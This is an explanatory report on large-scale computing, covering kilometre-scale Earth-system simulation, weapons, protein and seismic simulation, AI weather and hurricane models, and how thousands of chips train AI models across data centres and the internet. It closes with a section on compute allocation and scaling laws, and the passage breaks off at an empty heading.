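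The most detailed simulation of the whole Earth system so far, described in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), covers the atmosphere, land, ocean, vegetation and carbon cycle with cells 1.25 kilometres across. The grid has about 50 billion cells, and one copy of its contents takes up 8 terabytes, the combined memory of 128 good desktops. The simulation advances the atmosphere in steps of 10 seconds and the ocean, which changes more slowly, in steps of 60 seconds. The two exchange energy, water and carbon every 10 simulated minutes.

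On 20,480 of the chips in JUPITER, the German exaflop machine, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing, or about 15 atmospheric steps per second. At that rate, simulating 30 years of climate would take 75 days on most of Europe's fastest computer. The simulation needed at least 2,048 chips to hold it, and ten times as many made it only 4.5 times as fast. Adding chips leaves each with a smaller block, and accelerators are inefficient when they have too few grid cells to work on at once.

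### Why halving the grid spacing multiplies the work by 16

Suppose a model divides a fixed region into cubic cells. Halving the length of each cell's sides gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. The time step must also halve, so the model takes twice as many steps and the work grows by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16.

| Grid spacing | Cells | Time step | Steps per simulated day | Cell updates per simulated day |
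|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.5 million | 5 s | 17,280 | 43 billion |
| 1 km | 20 million | 2.5 s | 34,560 | 691 billion |
| 0.5 km | 160 million | 1.25 s | 69,120 | 11,059 billion |

Halving both the grid spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation takes 16 times the work but only eight times the memory, because the program overwrites old values as it goes. Making both ten times finer would take 10,000 times the work and 1,000 times the memory.

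In practice the increase is smaller, about eightfold according to Xue and colleagues, because weather models already have thin layers and do not need to halve them each time. Finer models also tend to include more complicated physics, however. Going from the 12-kilometre grid that American forecasters used in 2008 to a one-kilometre grid would still have taken 1,728 times the computing power. The finer grid matters because a 12-kilometre cell is larger than many thunderstorms, so the model can only estimate their effects with a rule of thumb. The researchers calculated that a 30-hour forecast of severe storms over the United States at one kilometre would take 70 hours on 3,000 processors, but forecasters needed it in about one hour.

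The deadline also makes parallel computing harder. If the work grows 16-fold and the forecast must still take an hour, a centre needs at least 16 times as many processors. Each processor then has half as many cells as before, but if its block runs the full height of the atmosphere, it has just as many cells along its edges. At each time step, it has to exchange the same amount of data in half the time.

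### Weapons, proteins, oil fields and rockets

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992. Its weapons laboratories have since had to judge by other means whether ageing plutonium, old explosives and replacement parts will still work. In 1999 Lawrence Livermore ran the first three-dimensional simulation of the explosion of a weapon's primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest. The run took about 20 days on some 1,000 processors of the Blue Pacific computer. One accelerator in El Capitan, the laboratory's current machine, has more than ten times the peak speed of all of Blue Pacific. The main limit of such simulations is that scientists can check them only against records of old tests and smaller laboratory experiments. Most of the results are also secret, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the simulations are.

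Molecular dynamics repeatedly calculates the forces between atoms and moves each atom a tiny distance. It rarely needs much memory, but the number of steps can be enormous. In 2010 D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, published a simulation of one millisecond of a small protein's motion, about 100 times longer than earlier simulations. With steps of 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, a millisecond takes 400 billion steps, or 25 years of computing at 500 steps per second. The laboratory used Anton, a 512-chip machine it had designed only for molecular dynamics, with a network fast enough for tens of thousands of steps per second.

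Relay Therapeutics, a drug company, later used long simulations to compare two proteins, FGFR1 and FGFR2, that look almost identical when still. One loop moved differently in the two, and the company's chemists used the difference to design lirafugratinib. The drug blocks FGFR2, which drives some cancers, but largely spares FGFR1, and it has shrunk tumours in clinical trials. The method's accuracy depends on approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, and many changes in proteins take much longer than a millisecond.

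Oil companies use large machines to look for oil and gas under the sea floor. A survey ship makes loud pulses of sound, and sensors record the echoes from rock layers below. A computer then simulates each pulse travelling down through an estimated model of the rock, runs the recorded echoes backwards in time, and marks the places where the two waves meet as likely boundaries between layers. Different nodes can handle a survey's many thousands of pulses separately, but each pulse requires a large wave simulation. Doubling the highest sound frequency in the calculation sharpens the picture but requires halving the grid spacing, so the 16-fold rule applies here too.

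The Italian company Eni ran its own imaging software on HPC4, a 1,600-node machine introduced in 2018. NVIDIA, which supplied the accelerators, quoted a bank analyst's estimate that analysing one exploration prospect took weeks at the time. Eni also used HPC4 to simulate how a field might behave once it had been found. Offshore Technology reported that the machine ran 100,000 detailed simulations of a reservoir in 15 hours, or about one every 14 minutes per node. According to the company, software on ordinary processors needs a few hours for a single run. The runs were independent, so this was high-throughput computing. It let engineers compare many possible versions of rock they cannot see directly, although only drilling shows which version is right. Eni's newest machine, HPC7, has 13,920 accelerators, and Eni's *HPC7, supercomputer at the service of energy* lists its uses as including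 geophysical exploration and studies of where to store carbon dioxide underground.

Engineers similarly simulate airflow to learn about designs before building them. In 2025 a team led from Georgia Tech simulated the exhaust of 33 rocket engines firing side by side. Hot gas from so many engines can flow back and overheat the base of the rocket, and high-altitude conditions are hard to reproduce on the ground. In tests on the largest American machines, the team's program handled 200 trillion grid points. AI Magazine's *The Gordon Bell Prize Winners Using Nvidia Supercomputers* lists fluid simulation among the fields shortlisted that year for the best-known award in high-performance computing. Most industrial users run far smaller simulations. A carmaker simulating a crash typically uses part of one cluster and wants the result overnight, so that engineers can change the design in the morning.

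### Old programs and new chips

Scientific programs often stay in use for decades, while the chips they run on change every few years. ICON, the program behind the 1.25-kilometre simulation, is written mostly in Fortran. Klocke and colleagues counted 2,728 lines in the part that calculates the motion of the air, and fewer than half of them describe the calculation. Most of the others are instructions to compilers about how to arrange the work on particular kinds of chip, or repeats of the same loops in a different order. A scientist who changes a formula may have to update several copies of it, including some for machines they cannot use.

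The team removed the machine-specific lines, leaving about 1,400, and extended a tool that reads the plain Fortran and generates code for each type of chip. The generated code ran faster than the hand-tuned version. The developers of SCREAM, an American atmosphere model, took the more expensive route of writing a new program from scratch. Moving to accelerators can be worth the effort. In tests of ICON at 10 kilometres, ordinary processors drew 4.4 times as much power as accelerators to reach the same speed. Older programs need less rewriting to run on machines without accelerators, such as LineShine and Fugaku.

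Chip design is a harder problem, because scientists have little influence over it. AI companies buy most accelerators, and they want low precision. NVIDIA's Rubin, presented in January 2026, has a 64-bit peak of 33 teraflop/s outside matrix multiplication, slightly less than the much older H100. Its 4-bit peak for training is 35,000 teraflop/s. NVIDIA offers software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with several lower-precision operations. This works well for multiplying dense matrices but is less useful for programs that do only a few operations on each number. AMD's MI430X instead has fast 64-bit circuits, and Oak Ridge has chosen it for its next supercomputer.

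The 64-bit figures overstate the damage to science, however. Klocke and colleagues found that memory speed, not arithmetic, limited their atmosphere model, and that the accelerators did not need their full supply of electricity. AI also needs fast memory, so chips built for AI have improved in the way that matters most to weather and climate models. Programs that do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic on each number they fetch, as in some quantum chemistry, lose the most.

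Scientists are also learning to store numbers in fewer bits. Wedi and Düben (2017), in *Extreme scaling for global weather forecasts at O(1km) horizontal resolution*, reported savings from running parts of the European weather model at 32 bits instead of 64. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) switched its daily forecasts to 32 bits in 2021 and used the saved computing time to model more layers of the atmosphere. The Georgia Tech rocket program stores many of its numbers in only 16 bits. Each change needs careful testing, because rounding errors that are harmless in a ten-day forecast might matter in a century-long simulation.

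### AI weather models

AI weather models learn from an archive of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. They train much as language models do, but they predict the weather several hours ahead rather than the next token, and the archive supplies the correct answer. To make a forecast, the trained model starts from current conditions and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

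Most of these archives are "reanalyses", which are partly simulated. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, especially over oceans and in earlier decades. To fill them, a physics-based model makes a short forecast, software corrects it towards the available observations, and the corrected state becomes the start of the next forecast. ECMWF's best-known reanalysis repeats this in 12-hour cycles and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the AI models trained on a baseline built with physics-based models.

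Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's TPUs. A physics model with 10-second steps would need about 130,000 steps for the same period, while an AI model can advance hours at a time. Google's system made 50 forecasts of each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. A single chip could make 1,000 forecasts in less than 17 hours. The larger number helps forecasters estimate the chance of rare events, such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The model predicts storm strength well even though its 28-kilometre grid cells are much coarser than those of the physics models that specialise in strength,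 and its developers do not fully understand why.

The model has also done well in live use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths had errors up to 30% smaller than those of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the center's. The most accurate strength forecasts came from HCCA, which the center uses to combine several models and correct their known biases.

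Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October, was the most dramatic case. Lowry (2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*) reported that Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, three days ahead. The main European and American physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The National Hurricane Center followed the AI model closely. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center predicted a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory, when many physics models still showed a weaker storm.

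These figures warrant caution. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the year's evidence on hurricanes comes mostly from the Pacific. James Franklin, who compiled the season's errors, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, are also co-authors of Google's paper on the model. Still, others can recalculate the errors, which are distances between forecast and recorded positions. The National Hurricane Center's verdict on the 2025 season was milder, finding the Google model slightly better than its own track forecasts at short range.

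A smaller average error does not always make a forecast more useful. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google's model had the lowest track error overall, but its early forecasts swung back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it settled on the right path sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a forecast that does not reverse every six hours. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, also raised the concern that forecasters do not know why the model gets the right answer.

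Other AI models have done worse, including ECMWF's own, which predicted storms' paths well but made the storms much too weak. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* traces much of the problem to a stage of training that scores the model on several consecutive steps. This tends to reward a smooth average of the possible outcomes, and an average of several hurricanes in slightly different places is a weak, broad storm. Without that stage, the model kept most of its accuracy on paths and matched the physics model on strength. ECMWF has since added a second AI system to correct the first one's errors, which cut the error in strength to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, Local 10 reported.

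### What still needs simulation

Even the best AI weather models depend on physics simulations for their training archive. They usually depend on them for the starting point of each forecast too, because forecast centres use a physics model to combine the latest observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Forecasters also learn more about the uncertainty from using both AI and physics models than from either alone, because the two make different types of errors, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026).

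Climate projections are a harder test for AI than weather forecasts. AI models learn from archives of past weather, which usually contain something similar to the next ten days but nothing from a much warmer world. Physics models also approximate, especially for clouds and plants, but their equations for air and heat remain valid at temperatures nobody has measured. This is a large part of the case for running physics models such as ICON at 1.25 kilometres, a resolution at which they can calculate large storms directly instead of relying on rules fitted to today's climate.

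AI models can learn from simulations when real-world data is scarce. Instruments have never recorded a great Cascadia earthquake, because the last one was in 1700, and a rocket that hasn't been built has no flight data. Once trained, a model can quickly answer questions that would otherwise need thousands more simulation runs. Livermore scientists used this approach at the National Ignition Facility, where a laser compresses tiny capsules of fuel for fusion experiments and weapons research. They trained an AI model on a large set of simulations and corrected it with data from earlier experiments. Before a shot in December 2022, they used it to estimate the chance of ignition at more than 70%. The shot achieved ignition, releasing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

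## How thousands of chips train one AI model

AI training needs wider coordination among processors than a weather simulation, where each processor mostly needs data from its neighbours. In training, the adjustment to each weight depends on all the text that the cluster has processed in that step, so thousands of chips have to combine their results every few seconds for weeks or months.

### One training step

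Each training step processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens long. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that the largest batch used to train DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, had 63 million tokens.

In the forward pass, the chips turn each token into a list of several thousand numbers and multiply these lists by the weights of one layer after another. They keep many of the intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. This pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the error would change if the weight rose slightly. A program called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages based on past gradients for every weight.

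One chip is not enough to train a model with 70 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB, and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight add 560 GB if stored at 4 bytes per number. Together they need almost nine times the memory of an H100. Computing time is an even bigger obstacle. With a batch of 8 million tokens, one step takes about 3.4 × 10^18 operations, or two hours and 20 minutes on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 per second. Training on a trillion tokens takes 125,000 such steps, which would take the chip 33 years. A thousand chips could finish a step in 8.4 seconds if they lost no time to communication.

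### Data parallelism and the cost of sharing gradients

Data parallelism gives every worker a full copy of the model and a different slice of the batch. A worker can be one chip or a group of chips. Each worker runs forward and backward passes, then the workers average their gradients so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

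The usual way to compute the average is a ring all-reduce. Each of N workers cuts its gradients into N pieces. In every round, each worker sends one piece to the next worker in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds, each worker holds the complete total for one piece. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished totals around the ring until everyone has all of them. Each worker therefore sends

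2 × (N − 1)/N × (size of the gradients),

which is close to twice the size of the gradients however many workers there are.

The gradients of the 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, and each worker sends about twice that, 280 GB, per step. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection, typical for one chip in a modern cluster, carries 50 GB per second and would take 5.6 seconds to send this. A server with eight chips and eight such connections would take 0.7 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, a good home connection, the exchange would take 6.2 hours, and 125,000 steps would take 89 years.

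Within a data centre, much of this traffic adds no time. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's chips start sharing a layer's gradients as soon as they have calculated them, while they continue the backward pass through earlier layers. The chips calculate the first layer's gradients last, so only that exchange has no calculation to overlap with.

Data parallelism has two limits. First, each worker needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Developers solve this by spreading each copy over many chips, which collect a layer's weights just before they need them. Second, beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves the update very little, so adding workers stops helping. Epoch AI, extrapolating from published research, estimates that size at about 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens.

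### Dividing the model itself

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices among several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue. This exchange normally happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for each piece of the batch.

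Suppose four chips share the 70-billion-weight model and process 8,000 tokens at a time, with each token represented by 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes. Each exchange adds up 131 MB of partial results, and each chip sends about 63 GB over the 320 exchanges. The arithmetic takes about two seconds. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) gives the link speeds of the JUPITER supercomputer. Chips within a node can send each other 150 GB per second, so the exchanges would take 0.4 seconds. Between nodes, each chip can send about 25 GB per second, so the exchanges would take 2.5 seconds, longer than the arithmetic.

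Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Only the activations at the boundary between two groups, and the matching gradients on the way back, cross the network. In the example above, that is 131 MB in each direction instead of 63 GB. The drawback is that the last group sits idle until work reaches it, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. With P groups and M pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (P − 1)/(M + P − 1) of the time. For 16 groups, that is 94% with one piece and 19% with 64.

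Mixture-of-experts models need another kind of division. Many of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. The chips still have to store all the weights, so developers place different experts on different chips. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold their experts and gets the results back. This exchange, called all-to-all because every chip may have something to send to every other, happens in the forward pass of each such layer and again in the backward pass. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), these exchanges can take up to 60% of the training time of a model like DeepSeek V3 without optimisation. Each token needs little arithmetic, so the chips have little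 calculation to do while the data is moving.

A European consortium ran into this problem on JUPITER, a general-purpose scientific supercomputer. Its test model had 952 billion weights, of which each token used 33 billion, and one copy took up 384 chips. The first version processed 90 tokens per second per chip. Engineers raised this to about 1,300 by removing most of the optimizer's network traffic and moving some activations into the ordinary processors' memory, among other changes. At six operations per token for each weight used, that is roughly a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak.

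Large training runs combine all these methods and match each one to a type of link. Li and colleagues describe the arrangement at Meta, where a zone is a part of a building with a particularly fast network:

| Method | Each chip or group holds | What crosses the network | How often | Where Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | Within a zone |
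| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens' numbers, to the experts and back | Several times per expert layer | Within a zone |
| Pipeline parallelism | Consecutive layers | Activations and their gradients | At each stage boundary, for each piece of the batch | Between zones |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, often spread over many chips | Gradients, and weights if the copy is spread out | Once per step for each layer | Between buildings |

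Since Llama 4, Meta has trained models this way on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. The best arrangement depends on the model, because the volume of gradients grows with the total number of weights, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a model with enough experts trains faster when its pipeline stages are in different buildings.

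### Failures and checkpoints

Because the chips wait for each other at every step, one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that training on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the chips and their memory.

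Writing a checkpoint is fairly quick. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion weights. Together with the two averages Adam keeps for each weight, at 4 bytes per number, they take up about 4.9 terabytes. The cluster's storage could absorb 2 terabytes per second, so saving a copy would take a few seconds at full speed. Most of the time lost to a failure goes to redoing the work since the last checkpoint, finding the fault and restarting. Meta reported that the run spent more than 90% of its time on effective training, so it lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption on average.

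Failures become more frequent as clusters grow, and if each chip fails independently, a cluster with ten times as many chips fails ten times as often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this effect that assumes each chip causes one interruption a year. When every failure stopped the whole run, 150,000 chips did useful work 72% of the time and 1.2 million chips only 27%. An "elastic" system, which drops the broken group of chips and continues with the rest, raised these figures to 88% and 58%.

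The researchers acknowledge that this failure rate is harsh. Llama 3's figures imply one unplanned interruption per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 870,000 chips to fail as often as the simulated one with 150,000. Newer and hotter chips may well fail more often than Meta's did, but the simulated losses are better read as a stress test than as a forecast.

### Reinforcement learning

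Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, and computers that generate separate answers do not need to exchange data with each other. They need a fairly recent copy of the model's weights, and they send back text. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB at 2 bytes per weight, while an answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that the generating machines often use a version of the model two to five steps out of date, so they can keep working while the new weights download.

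The weight adjustments still need tightly linked chips, but they can be the smaller part of the work. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training across many owners' machines, trained INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 nodes generated answers for training the 32-billion-weight model, using four times as much compute as the nodes that adjusted its weights. The company trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so the looser arrangement may not be the most convenient.

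### Linking one company's data centres

Companies have reason to spread a training run over several sites because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

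Epoch AI also analysed a much larger hypothetical run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each training step would take 4.8 seconds. To slow the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to share their gradients in about a quarter of a second. Light travels through 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds, well within that limit. The harder requirement is bandwidth, because each pair of neighbouring sites would need six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only an estimated $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres, excluding the chips.

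Such a run would use ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange at every step, so distance would not reduce the model's quality. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power for it, because a network between sites adds points of failure and needs permits in many states. Meta's engineers describe regions more than 200 km apart, connected by links with an eighth or less of the bandwidth inside a building. They are testing how well their current methods work under these conditions.

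### Exchanging updates rarely

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from Google DeepMind for sites connected by much weaker links. It divides the chips into islands, each with an identical copy of the model. Each island trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, without communicating with the others. Each island then calculates how much every weight has changed and shares these differences. A second optimizer treats the average difference as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. All the islands continue training from the result.

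Exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the traffic 100-fold. A later version spreads out the remaining traffic by sending a different fraction of the weights at each step, which avoids bursts. Islands can also round the differences to 4 or 8 bits or send only the largest ones.

Unlike the all-reduce, this method changes the result of training, because the islands' models drift apart between exchanges and their average differs from what a single run would have produced. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of islands, and going from one to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 islands would need six times the compute of a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

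Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets islands train without waiting for each other. A coordinating program merges whatever updates have arrived, and an island that breaks down rejoins later. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight islands did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the elastic system. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88% with 27% for conventional training, but the 58% is a fairer baseline because the 27% is for a system that stops completely at every failure.

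Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. This is the best evidence that the quality loss can be small, because Google trained the same kind of model both ways. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the dense models (those without experts) in the paper's scaling tests had at most 9 billion weights.

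### Runs over the open internet

Volunteers and small companies face a harder problem than Google does because their machines differ, join and leave during training, and may belong to people who want to cheat. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates these community training runs from large companies' multi-site training. The distinction matters for oversight because large data centres are easier to detect.

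Covenant-72B is the largest finished run of this kind with a published account of its training and the model's quality. About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run. A program checked whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors and left out those that didn't.

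Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and added the rest to later updates. This is 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits, or about 2 GB per participant per round. Lidin and colleagues give the download limit as 500 megabits per second, which doesn't fit their other figures. Fetching 2 GB from each of 16 others at that speed would take more than eight minutes. Fetching it in 70 seconds would take nearly 4 gigabits per second, so they may have meant megabytes.

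The table compares this run with other training runs over the internet, estimating computation at six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, where guessing earns 25%.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Share of time computing | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% | 32.7% |
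| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | – | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 94.5% | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 82% | – |

Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on 2 trillion tokens and released in 2023, scores 65.6% on MMLU in the same tests and beats Covenant-72B on five of the other six. The two models had different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't show how much the slow links reduced quality, but it does show what a run over such links can achieve. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

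Every participant in Covenant-72B needed enough memory for the whole model, which rules out nearly everyone. Pipeline parallelism avoids this but sends data far more often. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a test by the company Macrocosmos in which 48 older chips at five American data centres each held part of a 100-billion-weight model. The software shrank the activations passing between chips 64-fold, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, and synchronising the copies took a further 18% of the total time. Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost, having used about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B, so the test demonstrates speed but not that the method would produce a good model. Pluralis trained a smaller model, with 7.5 billion weights, on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards.

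0G Labs (2026) says it set an earlier record in July 2025 by training a 107-billion-weight model over links of one gigabit per second. The company announced a repeat run in March 2026, and outsiders will be able to test its claim better if it releases the weights and training records from that run.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier models. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used roughly 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and 700,000 times as much as the Orion-100B test. Epoch AI found a similar 1,000-fold gap in December 2025. It also estimated that the compute of internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, the gap would close in five and a half years.

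Epoch AI doubts that training runs over the public internet will catch up with the largest runs, mainly because it expects small projects to struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. That is enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, but only a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. Frontier companies have enough chips, but they can afford fast links between their own data centres, so they have little reason to train over the public internet.

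## How much AI research depends on computing power

Frontier developers divide their chips among the big training runs that produce finished models, inference for customers, and the many smaller experiments in which researchers try out ideas. Outsiders know least about the experiments, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

A typical experiment tests one change, such as a new way of routing tokens to experts or a different mix of training text. Researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether any advantage lasts as the models grow. They also run experiments to find good settings, such as how far the optimizer should move the weights at each step, or to rehearse parts of a large run before the company commits its chips to it for months. The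 compute used in large runs that engineers abandon also counts as experiment compute.

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, a pattern Epoch AI also finds at other laboratories. In 2025 inference grew to about half of total compute spending.

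A rough calculation suggests why final training runs can use such a small share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them, running at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, would need a little over eight days to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, the number used to train Grok 4. A company could do several such runs a year and still have those chips free for other work most of the time.

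These figures come from reported spending and guesses about individual models. The line between a final run and an experiment also depends partly on hindsight, because a company may decide whether to release a model only after training it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to track how such companies allocate compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

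### Scaling laws

Companies commit months of chip time to one training run partly because they can predict roughly how good the result will be. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that their loss fell along a smooth curve as the number of weights, the amount of training text and the compute grew. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

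Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) expresses a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The paper estimates E as 1.69, A as 406.4, α as 0.34, B as 410.7 and β as 0.28. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of compute removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations.

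Chinchilla, DeepMind's model from that paper, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among e^1.937, or about 6.9, equally likely tokens. The table shows what happens if a developer increases the compute tenfold and then tenfold again, keeping the ratio of 20 tokens per weight.

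| Training compute, FLOP | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 6.9 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 6.5 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 6.1 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Each removes about 29% of the remaining loss that training can reduce. Progress from compute alone is therefore predictable, but a developer has to multiply its spending for each new step.

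Both papers describe dense models that learned only by predicting text, whereas developers today use mixture-of-experts models and add a great deal of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's suggestion that companies could use pretraining loss as a shared limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. His figures, as IT之家 reports them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, include three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, with almost identical pretraining losses of 0.902 to 0.904. Their scores on a broad index of benchmarks were 127, 142.5 and 149. These gains also required compute, since reinforcement learning uses it, but the two scaling laws do not predict how large they should be.

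### Algorithmic efficiency

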